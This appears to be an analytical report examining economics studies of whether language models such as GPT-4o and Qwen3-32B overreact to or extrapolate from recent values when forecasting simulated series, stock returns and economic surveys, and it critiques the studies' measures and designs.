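Random slips alone produce b = −0.5 when ρ = 0, and the same reasoning gives b for any ρ. Suppose that a forecaster reports the correct forecast with slips of variance s², unrelated to one another and to the series. The correct revision is ρ times the latest shock, and since the shocks have a variance of 400, its variance is 400ρ². The reported revision also contains the slips in the new and the old forecast, which add 2s² to the variance. An upward slip in the new forecast raises the revision and lowers the error, so the covariance is −s². This gives

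b = −s² / (400ρ² + 2s²)

Any amount of random error makes b negative. It makes b most negative when ρ is low, because the correct revisions are then small and the errors account for most of the movement in the forecasts. Gao and colleagues read this pattern as a sign of human-like overreaction.

The table compares Qwen's results with those of three hypothetical forecasters. The last three columns are this report's calculations, not Gao and colleagues'. The slips have a standard deviation of 15, and the diagnostic forecaster adds θ = 0.39 times the latest rational revision. Both values were chosen to match Qwen at ρ = 1, so only the other rows test them.

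| True ρ | Qwen3-32B | No-change forecast | Correct forecast plus random slips | Diagnostic expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.50 | −0.50 | undefined (no revisions) |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.40 | −0.48 | −0.28 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.28 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.27 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.27 |
| 1 | −0.260 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

Repeating the latest value comes close to Qwen's result at ρ = 0 and fairly close up to ρ = 0.4, but matches it poorly at higher ρ. On a random walk, the no-change forecast is optimal and has a coefficient of zero, while Qwen's coefficient is about ten standard errors below zero. Several other explanations of overreaction also fail to account for the random-walk result. A misjudged mean or an understated change would leave forecasts of a random walk correct, and a forecaster who expects the usual persistence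 of economic series, somewhat below 1, would if anything underreact.

Diagnostic expectations can account for the result on a random walk. With θ = 0.39, which is close to the 0.34 that Afrouzi and colleagues estimated from people, a forecaster who sees the series rise from 0 to 20 expects 27.8 next. But under diagnostic expectations b would hardly vary with ρ, and Qwen's b varies a lot.

The forecaster that makes only random errors matches Qwen best. Its b is within 0.08 of Qwen's in every row, and within 0.02 whenever ρ is 0.6 or more. So a model with no overreaction bias that often misses the right answer by about 15 points would produce about the same coefficients that Gao and colleagues present as evidence of overreaction.

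Gao and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next token instead of picking at random. The model then gives essentially the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, but its errors can still vary from round to round. Each round brings a new list of numbers, and the answer can depend on details of the list that have nothing to do with the next value, for example because of faulty arithmetic.

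Qwen still forecasts poorly. At ρ = 0 the right forecast is always zero, yet the standard deviation of Qwen's one-step forecasts was 18.9, almost as large as that of the series itself. Slips of 15 points explain only part of the spread in its forecasts. They would produce a standard deviation of 15 at ρ = 0 and about 31 at ρ = 0.8, where Qwen's was 34.5. The difference could come from larger slips, or from slips combined with some real overreaction.

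The forecasts also responded to more than the latest value. At ρ = 0.6, the series has a standard deviation of 25 and the best forecasts have one of 15, but Qwen's had one of 24.9. If Qwen had used only the latest value, its forecasts would have had to move almost one-for-one with it to vary this much, and b would have been near the no-change figure of −0.20. Since b was −0.362, other influences, whether older values or plain error, contributed a good deal to the result.

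Gao and colleagues report the strongest bias at ρ = 0, where b is least informative. The series is then pure noise, which no forecast can predict, so b depends only on how the new and old forecasts vary. If they vary by the same amount, b is −0.5, whatever the cause of the variation. The published standard deviations of Qwen's forecasts, 18.9 one step ahead and 21.2 two steps ahead, imply a b of −0.44 if the two forecasts are uncorrelated, which is about what Gao and colleagues found.

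They could resolve this by regressing the forecasts they already have on the latest value, as Bini and colleagues did, because random errors would then cancel out. Bordalo and colleagues' check on professional forecasters, which uses the error at one horizon and the revision at another, would help less. A model produces both forecasts in one answer, so a misreading of the numbers could easily affect both.

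### GPT-4o and simulated market returns

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on simulated stock market returns. For each of 1,164 months from 1927 to 2023, they simulated 12 monthly returns with the same mean and standard deviation as the market's actual returns over the preceding year. They did this seven times, with autocorrelations of −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. (Autocorrelation corresponds to ρ here, and a negative value means that a return above the mean tends to be followed by one below it.) GPT-4o was given the 12 returns and predicted whether the market would go up, stay unchanged or go down over the next six months. They scored these answers 1, 0 and −1 and regressed them on the past returns.

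The next table compares GPT-4o's loading on the latest return with the response the data warranted. The middle column, calculated for this report, shows how much the expected six-month total return changes when the latest monthly return is ten percentage points above the mean.

| Autocorrelation | Warranted effect on six-month return | GPT-4o's loading on the latest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +42 points | 6.6 |
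| 0 | none | 6.4 |
| −0.9 | −2 points | 5.9 |

A loading of 6.4 means the score rises by 0.064 for each extra percentage point of return. GPT-4o leaned towards "up" after a good month by almost the same amount in all three cases, although a good month strongly predicted a higher return in the first, predicted nothing in the second and predicted a slightly lower return in the third. The loadings on all the earlier months were also positive.

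Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4o therefore overreacts most when persistence is low, and they call this consistent with human behaviour. The resemblance is weak, since anyone who ignores persistence altogether will also overreact most when it is low. Their response stays the same as persistence falls, while the warranted response shrinks. People do take persistence into account. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, their perceived persistence rose from 0.45 to 0.99 as the true value went from 0 to 1, whereas GPT-4o's loading rose by only about a tenth over a range of autocorrelations almost twice as wide.

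The short history is a weak excuse, because twelve values are usually enough to distinguish an autocorrelation of −0.9 from one of 0.9. At −0.9, returns jump from one side of their mean to the other nearly every month, while at 0.9 they drift. It is hard to tell from twelve values whether autocorrelation is 0 or 0.3.

Knowledge of real markets can explain why the loading was flat, but not why it was so high. The prompt called the numbers monthly stock returns, which have almost no autocorrelation in real markets, so a well-informed forecaster could reasonably have dismissed a year of apparent zigzags as chance. But that forecaster would also have ignored the latest return, whereas GPT-4o gave it weight.

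A small positive loading would also have been justified because the simulated series had different means, copied from different periods of market history, so high past returns were evidence of a high mean. With no autocorrelation, all 12 months are equally informative about the mean and should get equal weight. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o actual market returns, the loading on the latest month was more than four times the loading on the oldest. If the loadings on simulated returns declined with age in a similar way, learning about the mean explains only a small part of the response to the latest return.

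The three-way answers do not record the size of the expected change. An answer of "up" could mean a gain of 1 percent or 20 percent, so the loadings cannot be converted into estimates of perceived persistence and compared with those for people or for the models in the chart experiment. The loadings clearly show that GPT-4o did not adjust to the series, but they do not show how far off its forecasts were.

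### Forecasting demand

A failure to adjust would also appear in sales forecasts. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave language models nine published experiments on how people manage inventories, auctions and supply chains. In one, by Kremer and others (2011), participants forecast demand that had both temporary and permanent shocks. Almost every surprise in a stable market is temporary, so a forecast should barely change after one, while surprises in an unstable market tend to last, so the forecast should move most of the way to the latest demand figure. People adjust their forecasts too much in stable markets and too little in unstable ones.

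Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of the Llama and Qwen models, all without the extended reasoning that some newer models do before answering. Across the nine experiments, the models largely reproduced the results of the original hypothesis tests, often matching both the direction of an effect and its statistical significance. This overall match does not establish that the models made both human errors in the forecasting task. A forecaster who always moved halfway towards the latest figure would make both errors. The task is useful because it can reveal underreaction, which would not result from repeating the latest value or extrapolating trends.

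Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often failed to reproduce the spread of human answers. This is a further problem for comparisons based on b, because if a model's answers are less scattered than people's, its b will be closer to zero even when both respond to news in the same way.

### Why the results differ

The three groups of economists differed in almost every choice they made:

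| | Bini and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Three large, three smaller | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o |
| Format | Chart | Numbers | Numbers |
| Past values shown | 40 to 44 | 40 | 12 |
| Question | Future values | Future changes | Market up, unchanged or down |
| Measure | Perceived persistence | b | Loading on past returns |
| Effect of random slips on the measure | None on average | Makes it negative | None on average |

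The choice of measure could explain most of the disagreement between Bini et al. and Gao et al. A model that responds correctly to the latest value on average but often misses by 15 points would count as rational in the chart experiment but as overreacting at every ρ in the Qwen experiment. GPT-4 and Qwen3-32B may therefore have behaved quite similarly.

Asking Qwen to forecast changes could have added to its apparent bias if the model understated them. But this would have no effect on a random walk, so it can't fully explain the apparent bias.

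A chart of 40 values may also help a model by showing the long-run mean as the level around which the line moves, whereas a model given a list of numbers has to calculate or approximate the mean. Afrouzi and colleagues reduced overreaction in people by drawing a line at that level. However, GPT-4o overreacted both to charts in Bini and colleagues' experiment and to numbers in Chen and colleagues', so charts do not prevent overreaction in every model.

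A subtler difference is whether the model can see earlier rounds. Bini and colleagues kept the whole conversation in the prompt, so a model could stay consistent with its previous forecast. If a model sees only a fresh list of values in each round, it makes its old and new forecasts of the same outcome independently, and the difference between them contains two separate errors. Random slips distort b the most in this case.

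Finally, the models differ, and none of these experiments tests the same model on two versions of the task with everything else held constant. A quick experiment would answer most of these questions by showing one model identical series as charts and as numbers, and asking for values in half of the prompts and changes in the other half.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a replication of these experiments on the leading models of late 2026. The newest model tested in the experiments is Qwen3-32B, from 2025, and most of the others are at least two generations old.

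The nearest recent work is *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), which gives simulated returns to AI agents that build their own forecasting models. In its main simulation, one variable predicts between 0 and 1 percent of the variation in returns, and seven other candidates are persistent series unrelated to returns. This tests whether an agent can find a faint signal without mistaking irrelevant trends for predictors. It does not measure how strongly the agent responds to the latest return, so it cannot show whether newer models still overreact.

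The older experiments would probably need changes before anyone repeated them with agents that can run code. Such an agent can estimate ρ, the persistence of a series, with a standard regression instead of judging it by eye, and the regression is fairly accurate on a 40-value series. The agent's forecasts would then reflect its choice of method more than any habit of overweighting recent news. To study that habit, a researcher would have to withhold the tools. Agents may also exploit flaws in the simulation. In one version of the task, shocks recurred because they came from a limited pool, and some of the agents' forecasting models searched for repeated sequences of returns and used them to predict the next return.

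## Forecasts of real stock returns from past returns and charts

Forecasts of real share prices are harder to grade than forecasts of artificial series because nobody knows exactly what the best forecast is. But many people have forecast real shares too, so a researcher can give a language model the same stocks in the same weeks and compare its forecasts with the human ones. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, the model that hardly adjusted to persistence in their simulated markets.

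### The human contests

The human forecasts come from Forcerank, an online platform that ran weekly contests until 2018. In *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross-section*, Da, Huang and Jin (2020) analysed 1,396 contests held between February 2016 and December 2017, with 1,045 participants. In each contest, people ranked ten stocks, usually from one industry such as biotechnology or fast food, by expected performance over the next week. Accurate rankings earned points and a place on a leader board. Participants could not see each other's rankings, and each began from a random order, so they had little opportunity to copy.

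Da and colleagues gave the top stock in each ranking a score of 10 and the bottom stock a score of 1. They then regressed each stock's average score across participants on its return in each of the previous 12 weeks. All 12 coefficients were positive, and the latest week's was by far the largest. When a stock's return in that week was ten percentage points higher, people ranked it about 1.1 places higher. News coverage and changes in analysts' earnings forecasts did not explain the pattern. The same pattern appeared in the purchases of short-term traders at a discount broker in the 1990s, so it is not limited to the contest.

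To summarise the 12 loadings, Da and colleagues fitted a formula with two main parameters:

score = constant + λ₁ · (weighted average of the past 12 weekly returns)

Each week in the average has λ₂ times the weight of the week that followed it. A high λ₁ means that the score responds strongly to past returns, and a low λ₂ means that it responds mostly to the latest ones. The degree of extrapolation is

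λ₁ · (1 − λ₂)

The weights sum to 1, so the latest week's weight is very close to 1 − λ₂. The degree of extrapolation is therefore roughly the loading on the latest week alone. Da and colleagues estimated λ₁ at 23.83 and λ₂ at 0.59, which gives a degree of 9.8.

Financial professionals extrapolated less than other people, but they still extrapolated. With returns measured relative to the contest average, the degree of extrapolation was about 6 for professionals and 15 for others. Practice in the contests did not seem to reduce extrapolation. Of the 35 most active participants, only one clearly bet against recent returns, and the others did not extrapolate less over time.

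The rankings were also wrong on average. Over the following week, the 20% of stocks that people ranked lowest returned about 0.08 percentage points a day more than the 20% they ranked highest.

### GPT-4o in the same contests

Chen and colleagues entered GPT-4o in 1,283 Forcerank contests from the same two years. For each contest, they gave the model a grid of 12 weekly returns for each of ten stocks, without names or dates, and asked it to predict the ranking of the next week's returns. They compared its rankings only with human rankings submitted after the latest week had ended, when participants could see that week's full return.

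GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.28 with the human rankings. The table shows how much each ranking and the stock's actual return changed when the return in a given past week was ten percentage points higher.

| Week of the past return | People's ranking | GPT-4o's ranking | Actual return next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | +1.3 places | +3.9 places | +0.1 points (not significant) |
| Second latest | +0.2 places | +0.3 places | −0.3 points |
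| Third latest | +0.2 places | +0.2 places | −0.4 points |
| Fourth latest | +0.3 places | +0.1 places | −0.3 points |

GPT-4o responded about three times as strongly as people did to the latest week's return. Its degree of extrapolation was 38.03 (λ₁ = 40.72, λ₂ = 0.07), compared with 12.19 for people (λ₁ = 16.98, λ₂ = 0.28). GPT-4o gave each earlier week's return 7 percent of the weight it gave the following week's, while people gave it 28 percent.

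In a second regression, Chen and colleagues replaced each past return with the stock's rank among the ten that week. A stock that ranked one place higher in the latest week was 0.91 places higher in GPT-4o's forecast, compared with 0.30 places in the human forecast. Past ranks explained 84 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings. GPT-4o must have come close to repeating last week's order in most contests, which is the equivalent of a no-change forecast.

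This also explains the correlation with people's rankings. If two forecasters' rankings have correlations of 0.91 and 0.30 with last week's order and are otherwise unrelated, they should have a correlation of about 0.27 with each other. Chen and colleagues found that people's and GPT-4o's rankings remained related after controlling for past returns, and suggest that the two share something beyond a simple response to those returns. But the relationship disappeared when the controls were the stocks' past ranks. The two sets of rankings therefore agree because both favour last week's winners, with no sign of agreement about anything else.

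The loading measures how consistently a forecaster's ranking follows past returns, but not how large a return they expect. Because forecasters only rank the ten stocks, someone who thinks last week's winners will do better by a hundredth of a percentage point gives the same ranking as someone who expects another boom. GPT-4o's larger loading therefore doesn't show that it expected trends to be three times as strong as people did.

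People also knew the companies' names and could read the news, while GPT-4o saw only past returns. Those returns explained 4 percent of the variation in people's rankings and 35 percent in GPT-4o's. Chen and colleagues partly tested whether the difference in information mattered by adding company data to the prompt, such as market value, revenue, profit margins and price-to-earnings ratio. The loading on the latest week barely changed, from 38.8 to between 36 and 37.5. A lack of company data therefore does not explain that loading, but the prompts still contained no news.

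### Did the forecasts point the wrong way?

Chen and colleagues describe GPT-4o's extrapolation as counterproductive because returns in the sample tended to reverse. The table shows that the reversal came from the second, third and fourth most recent weeks. GPT-4o's main error was therefore to give nearly all its weight to the latest week's return, which had no clear relation to the next week's return and should have received a weight of about zero.

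This explains why its rankings predicted returns only weakly, and in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues divided the rankings into the extrapolative part, which the λ formula predicts, and the remainder. When the extrapolative part was one place higher, returns over the next week were 0.0038 percentage points a day lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With controls for company size, profitability and other characteristics, the difference grew to 0.0108 points a day, 1.9 standard errors from zero. When GPT-4o had 24 weeks of returns, the difference was 2.2 standard errors from zero with the same controls. These results are weak evidence that the extrapolative part predicted returns with the wrong sign.

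### Gains and losses

If GPT-4o had absorbed the habits of human investors, it might also treat gains and losses as they do. Chen and colleagues estimated separate loadings for gains and losses and found that people in the contests reacted more strongly, and for longer, to losses. A 10 percent loss in the latest week lowered a stock by 1.7 places in the human rankings, while a 10 percent gain raised it by only 1.0. Losses from 12 weeks earlier still lowered a stock's ranking, but gains more than a week old did not raise it.

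Unlike people, GPT-4o gave recent gains more weight than recent losses. A 10 percent gain in the latest week raised a stock's ranking by 4.1 places, and a 10 percent loss lowered it by 3.6. The gap was wider with 24 weeks of returns in the prompt, when the gain raised the ranking by 3.9 places and the loss lowered it by 2.6. GPT-4o resembled people only for older weeks, where it tended to give losses more weight than gains.

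Despite this difference, GPT-4o's pattern could still have human origins. Da and colleagues explain people's stronger reaction to losses by salience, or how much something stands out. They found that people responded more to returns in weeks with heavy news coverage of the stock. GPT-4o saw an anonymous grid without headlines, so nothing in its prompt would have made a loss stand out in this way. But the result limits the resemblance to one feature, a positive response to past returns that is strongest for the latest one.

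### Charts, new labels and later data

GPT-4o may have repeated last week's order simply because that is the easiest way to rank stocks from a grid of numbers. Price charts make this shortcut harder, because no single number on a chart gives last week's return. Chen and colleagues charted each stock's daily prices over 12 weeks, scaled to start at 100, and asked GPT-4o to rank the ten stocks from the images.

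The loading on the latest week fell from 38.8 to 6.3, about half the human figure. The loadings on earlier weeks declined gradually, through 5.0, 3.7 and 2.8, and all were positive. GPT-4o still favoured stocks that had risen, but no longer concentrated on the latest week. Chen and colleagues suggest that the loadings are smaller because weekly returns are hard to read off a daily chart. This is probably part of the reason, since past returns explained only 2 percent of the variation in these rankings. But the change also suggests that the form of the prompt produced much of the original result.

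Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the same numbers but described them as quarterly changes in each company's cash flow, and asked it to rank the companies by their cash flow in the next quarter. The loading on the latest figure was 39.5, nearly identical to the loading for returns. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a January 2026 talk by coauthor Clifton Green, interprets this as a generic tendency to extrapolate.

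The relabelled question is flawed because it supplies changes in cash flow but calls for a ranking of cash flow itself. A company whose cash flow has risen in recent quarters may well have a high cash flow in the next one, so a positive loading is not necessarily an error. However, that reasoning would give all the changes about equal weight. GPT-4o gave the latest change ten times the weight of the one before, just as it had with returns, so its answers seem to have depended little on what the numbers meant.

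The last check tests for look-ahead leakage, because GPT-4o's training data could include the returns of 2016 and 2017, although the prompts did not identify the stocks. Chen and colleagues created new contests from randomly chosen stocks, some before the model's training cutoff in December 2023 and some after it. The loading on the latest week was 23.3 before the cutoff and 25.6 after it, so leakage cannot explain the extrapolation. Leakage was an unlikely explanation anyway, since a model that remembered the outcomes should have forecast them better.

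### Forecasts for the whole market

Chen and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with a survey by the American Association of Individual Investors. Members predict the market's direction over the next six months, as GPT-4o did in the simulated markets. For each of 438 months from 1987 to 2024, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the previous 12 monthly returns of the S&P 500 and asked it the same question. They scored its answers as before, and measured human optimism as the share of members expecting a rise minus the share expecting a fall.

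This task has only one series, so a model can't answer by sorting. GPT-4o still extrapolated. Its loading on the latest month's return was 9.17, and its loadings on all 12 past months were positive and significant. For people, the loading on the latest month was 1.42, and only the loadings on the latest three months were clearly above zero. None of the 12 past returns significantly predicted the market's actual return over the next six months. The market rose by 0.73 percent a month on average, so a forecaster with no other information would have done well to answer "up" every time.

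According to Markus' Academy, models extrapolate market returns more strongly than people and from further back. The claim about strength depends on how one compares the two scales. The human figure is an average over many people who disagree, so it varies much less than a model's single answer, which must be 1, 0 or −1. When the latest monthly return was ten points higher, human optimism rose by 0.8 of its standard deviation and GPT-4o's score rose by 1.3 of its own. Measured this way, GPT-4o responded about 1.6 times as strongly as people, compared with more than six times based on the raw loadings.

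The second part is more secure, and surprising given the stock-ranking contests. In the market forecasts, GPT-4o's loading on the return from six months back was 37 percent of its loading on the latest month's return, compared with 15 percent for people. In the contests, GPT-4o's weights on past returns fell off faster than people's. If it had learned a fixed human rule for weighting the past, its weights should have differed from people's in the same direction in both tasks. The format of the task seems to have mattered more. A grid of ten stocks may make it natural to sort by the latest figure, whereas a single series may lead to a judgement about whether the year as a whole was good.

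The study covers other companies' models only in its market forecasts. The next table shows their loadings on the latest month's return.

| Model | Loading on the latest month | Correlation with GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.17 | – |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 8.94 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.64 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 12.04 | 0.67 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview both reason at length before answering, but they still extrapolated here. All four models are now at least a generation old.

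### Optimism and narrow intervals

Chen and colleagues found two other biases that are easy to confuse with extrapolation. They randomly chose 500 pairs of a stock and a month, gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for each, and asked for the next month's return and a range that should contain it 80 percent of the time.

The forecasts averaged 2.0 percent, while the returns in the prompts averaged 1.38 percent and the stocks later returned 1.12 percent. The forecasts were therefore optimistic, which is different from extrapolation because optimism makes forecasts too high after both good and bad months, while extrapolation makes them rise and fall too much with recent returns. Actual returns vary so much that the gap between forecast and actual returns could be chance in a sample of this size. But the first version of the study by Chen and colleagues, from September 2024, found almost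 the same gap in 10,000 cases, with forecasts of 2.2 percent and actual returns of 1.15 percent.

GPT-4o's ranges were too narrow, containing the actual return only 69 percent of the time. Most of the misses were returns above the range, because GPT-4o underestimated how often individual stocks make very large gains. Its ranges were still much more accurate than those of financial executives, whose 80 percent ranges for the market contained the outcome only 36 percent of the time in an earlier survey. The 2024 version of the paper reported 77 percent for GPT-4o, so it is unclear how serious this bias is.

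GPT-4o's return forecasts also depended on the type of chart. They were 1.76 percentage points higher when it saw a bar chart of returns than when it saw a chart of prices. People showed the opposite pattern in an experiment by Glaser, Iliewa and Weber.

### Qwen's forecasts in percentages

Gao and colleagues gave the untuned Qwen3-32B the last 12 monthly returns of S&P 500 companies, again without names or dates, and asked it to forecast the next month's return as a number. Unlike rankings and up-or-down answers, these forecasts show how large a return the model expects. The study produced 51,724 of them for 2016 to 2024.

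| Month of the past return | Loading of Qwen's forecast | Loading of the actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.394 | −0.048 |
| Second latest | 0.111 | −0.020 |
| Third latest | 0.035 | −0.026 |
| Twelfth latest | 0.025 | −0.019 |

When a stock's latest monthly return was ten percentage points higher, Qwen's forecast for the next month was 3.9 points higher (a loading of 0.394), while the actual return was about half a point lower (a loading of −0.048). Gao and colleagues measured each company against its own average over the nine years, which makes even unpredictable returns seem to reverse slightly, with a loading of about −0.01. The actual loading was also only 1.85 standard errors from zero. Qwen's loading is far too high whether returns reverse slightly or are unpredictable.

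Past returns explained less than 1 percent of the variation in actual returns, so a rational forecaster who had only these returns would have given nearly the same forecast for every stock. Qwen's forecasts had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, half that of the actual returns. Higher forecasts went with lower actual returns, but the forecasts explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in those returns. The main harm to an investor who followed the forecasts would be false confidence that some stocks were about to do much better than others.

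Qwen's forecasts averaged 1.1 percent a month, the same as the actual returns. A model can therefore extrapolate strongly without the overall optimism found in GPT-4o.

Random errors could explain Qwen's results on artificial series, but they do not change the coefficient on past returns, so Qwen does overreact, at least when the numbers are stock returns. Its overreaction is similar in size to people's on pure noise in the Mechanical Turk experiment, where perceived persistence was 0.45, although those people were not forecasting stocks.

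### A belief about shares or a habit with numbers?

Chen and colleagues attribute the extrapolation to human discussion of markets in the training data. GPT-4o's explanations of its market forecasts fit this account, because they usually cited positive returns in recent months and momentum, as a market commentator might. But the prompts contained only 12 returns, which left little else to cite, and a model can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer. GPT-4o could also identify extrapolation as a common investor error and summarise the research on reversals, so its training text evidently included criticism of extrapolation as well as examples of it.

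When the numbers were cash flows instead of returns, GPT-4o's loading stayed the same to within 2 percent. This suggests a general habit of extrapolating, because the loading should have changed if the model had learned specifically that winning shares keep winning. However, commentators also extrapolate company results such as cash flow, so the test can't distinguish a habit learned from financial talk from one that applies to any sequence.

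The comparison with people has a similar problem. Forcerank participants ranked companies they had heard of, while GPT-4o ranked rows of numbers, so their different loadings reflect different information as well as different habits. Giving people the same anonymous grid would remove the difference in information, and they might well sort it by the latest week too.

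## Expectations drawn from news and simulated surveys

People who answer economic surveys have usually followed the news, so a language model that reads news is closer to their situation than one that sees only a list of returns. Several groups of economists have given models headlines or economic statistics and compared their answers with real survey responses. A human-like answer is harder to interpret here, because the model may have produced it in any of three ways.

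When a language model is asked for a forecast, it may give its own, role-play (predict what a certain kind of person would say), or recall what happened, because its training text covers the period. For example, if someone asks a model today to put itself in December 2020 and forecast American inflation for 2021, an answer of 2 percent could be the model's own forecast or a good guess at what economists expected at the time, while an answer of 7 percent probably comes from memory.

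Only a model's own forecasts are direct evidence of inherited bias. A model can convincingly play a trend-chasing investor without sharing that investor's bias, just as a finance professor can explain trend-chasing without doing it.

### Headlines from the Wall Street Journal

Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, sampled 300 Wall Street Journal articles from each month between 1984 and 2021 and gave the headlines to GPT-3.5 one at a time. The prompt asked whether the news would increase or decrease the S&P 500. Separate prompts asked the same about 13 economic variables, such as consumer prices and housing starts. GPT-3.5 could also answer "uncertain", which it did 58 percent of the time for the S&P 500 and 86 percent of the time for consumer prices. Bybee then combined the other answers from each period into a balance:

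balance = (increases − decreases) / (increases + decreases)

In an average month, about 43 of the 300 headlines produced a definite answer about consumer prices. If 25 of these were "increase" and 18 were "decrease", the balance would be (25 − 18)/43, or 0.16.

For the stock market, the three-month balance had a correlation of 0.59 with the survey of chief financial officers and 0.35 with the survey of individual investors. These are similar to the correlations that Greenwood and Shleifer found between human surveys. The next table shows how GPT-3.5's balance and the two surveys correlated with other measures. GPT-3.5 has two columns because the surveys cover different dates.

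| Correlation with | GPT-3.5, monthly | Individual investors | GPT-3.5, quarterly | Financial officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market return over the past 12 months | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Money flowing into equity funds | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Dividends relative to share prices | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Return predicted from dividends and interest rates | −0.40 | −0.51 | −0.52 | −0.60 |

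GPT-3.5 was more optimistic after the market had risen, although the quarterly correlation of 0.12 could be due to chance. Like people, it was less optimistic when dividends were high relative to share prices, which is when later returns have tended to be high. Later returns tended to be lower when GPT-3.5 was more optimistic, and the same was true of the human surveys.

Bybee discusses the cause in Chicago Booth's *In Its Expectations Economy AI Is Surprisingly Human*. GPT-3.5 had to explain each answer, and it gave good news about a company as a reason its share price would rise. But investors bid up the shares as soon as they hear the news, so the news is little help in predicting later returns.

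The fault may lie in the question rather than the model, because the prompt asked what "this news" would do to the index without giving a time horizon. An economist could correctly answer "increase" to good news, meaning the immediate reaction, without expecting unusual returns afterwards. If GPT-3.5 read the question this way, its balance would rise with past returns simply because good news had lifted the market in the same months. Asking for the return over the 12 months starting tomorrow would remove the ambiguity.

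Even if the answers were forecasts of returns, they would not show what GPT-3.5 was extrapolating. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, a discussion of Bybee's work, Chaudhry (2025) points out that high returns usually coincide with growing profits. A model might therefore expect high returns because recent returns were high, or because it expects profits to keep growing. Chaudhry suggests separating these explanations with invented headlines that combine high returns with falling profits, or low returns with growing profits.

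GPT-3.5 was generally pessimistic. It answered "decrease" for the S&P 500 almost twice as often as "increase", although the market rose over the period. The cause could be the model's prior or a newspaper's preference for bad news. Chaudhry also suggests testing the model on celebrity gossip, which would help distinguish the two by showing what the model predicts when the news is irrelevant.

### Did the model underreact to economic news?

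For the economic variables, Bybee compared GPT-3.5 with the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Across all 13 variables, GPT-3.5's balance correlated 0.26 with revisions to the professionals' consensus but only 0.07 with the level of their forecasts. This makes sense because headlines report what has changed.

Bybee then tested for underreaction by correlating the balance with the professionals' forecast errors. The correlation was 0.14 and statistically significant, meaning that when the headlines pointed to a rise in a variable, the outcome tended to be higher than the professionals had forecast. The professionals' forecast revisions had a similar correlation with their errors, 0.12, but it was not significant. Bybee concludes that GPT-3.5's expectations show the same underreaction as the consensus.

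The test shows that the professionals underreacted to the news in the headlines, but not that GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 never gave a numerical forecast of inflation or output, so it had no forecast errors to test. A rational reader of the same headlines would also produce a positive correlation, by noticing changes that the professionals had not fully taken into account. To test GPT-3.5, Bybee would need two successive numerical forecasts of the same outcome from the model.

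Underreaction in such a test would not contradict the overreaction in other experiments, because a model with human biases could underreact in Bybee's design and overreact in the others. Individual professionals often overreact while their consensus underreacts, because each knows things that the others don't. GPT-3.5's balance is also a kind of consensus, since it averages answers that are each based on a different headline. But when GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B forecasts a series from its past values, it has all the relevant information in one prompt, like an individual forecaster.

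Averaging does not hide extrapolation of stock returns in the same way, because everyone can see how the market has done. If all investors give the same past return too much weight, their average forecast will reflect the same error. To check whether averaging matters for GPT-3.5, a researcher could put a whole month's headlines into one prompt and see whether the forecasts move more.

### Simulated professional forecasters

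In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) collected public information about the survey's real participants, including their education, employer and job title, and instructed GPT-4o mini to answer as each of them. The prompt also contained the economic data available at the time and the human panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. The model then gave numerical forecasts of more than 20 variables for the current quarter and the next four, for every survey from 1999 to 2023.

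The simulated and human medians were close; for inflation, they differed by 0.3 percentage points one quarter ahead and by 0.01 points four quarters ahead. The simulated forecasts were often more accurate than the human ones, including in 63 to 81 percent of surveys for real GDP and unemployment. The advantage was smaller for short-term interest rates, where the average error four quarters ahead was 1.15 points for GPT-4o mini and 1.21 for people.

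These forecasts are weak evidence about inherited bias because the prompt already contained human forecasts. Hansen and colleagues found that the simulated panel also reproduced how human forecasts change from one survey to the next. But a model that slightly adjusts last quarter's human median from the prompt will reproduce much of that pattern, including any underreaction, even if it learned no such bias in training.

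Hansen and colleagues tested how much each input mattered by removing one after another. Forecast errors for real GDP rose by 4 to 15 percent without the personal details, and by 8 to 37 percent without the economic data as well. When they also removed the past human forecasts, errors rose by 53 to 757 percent. They take this as evidence that human forecasts carry valuable judgement. However, GPT-4o mini then had no recent information about the economy, so the comparison can't separate the value of the forecasters' judgement from the value of knowing roughly how large GDP was.

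GPT-4o mini's forecasts sometimes departed from the human forecasts in its prompt. After the financial crisis, when short-term interest rates were near zero, the professional forecasters kept predicting that rates would rise within a year. GPT-4o mini's forecasts stayed near zero until rates began to rise in 2015. The model may have estimated the persistence of rates better than the professionals did, or it may have drawn on training data showing that rates stayed low.

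In *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025), describing a different economist in each prompt may not have created different forecasters. The study used GPT-4o and 2,368 invented economists to simulate the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, for 50 quarterly surveys from 2013 to 2025. The simulated forecasts were about as accurate as the human panel's, but prompts with no description of an economist did just as well. The invented economists also agreed far more than real ones. The typical standard deviation of their inflation forecasts for the following year was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among people.

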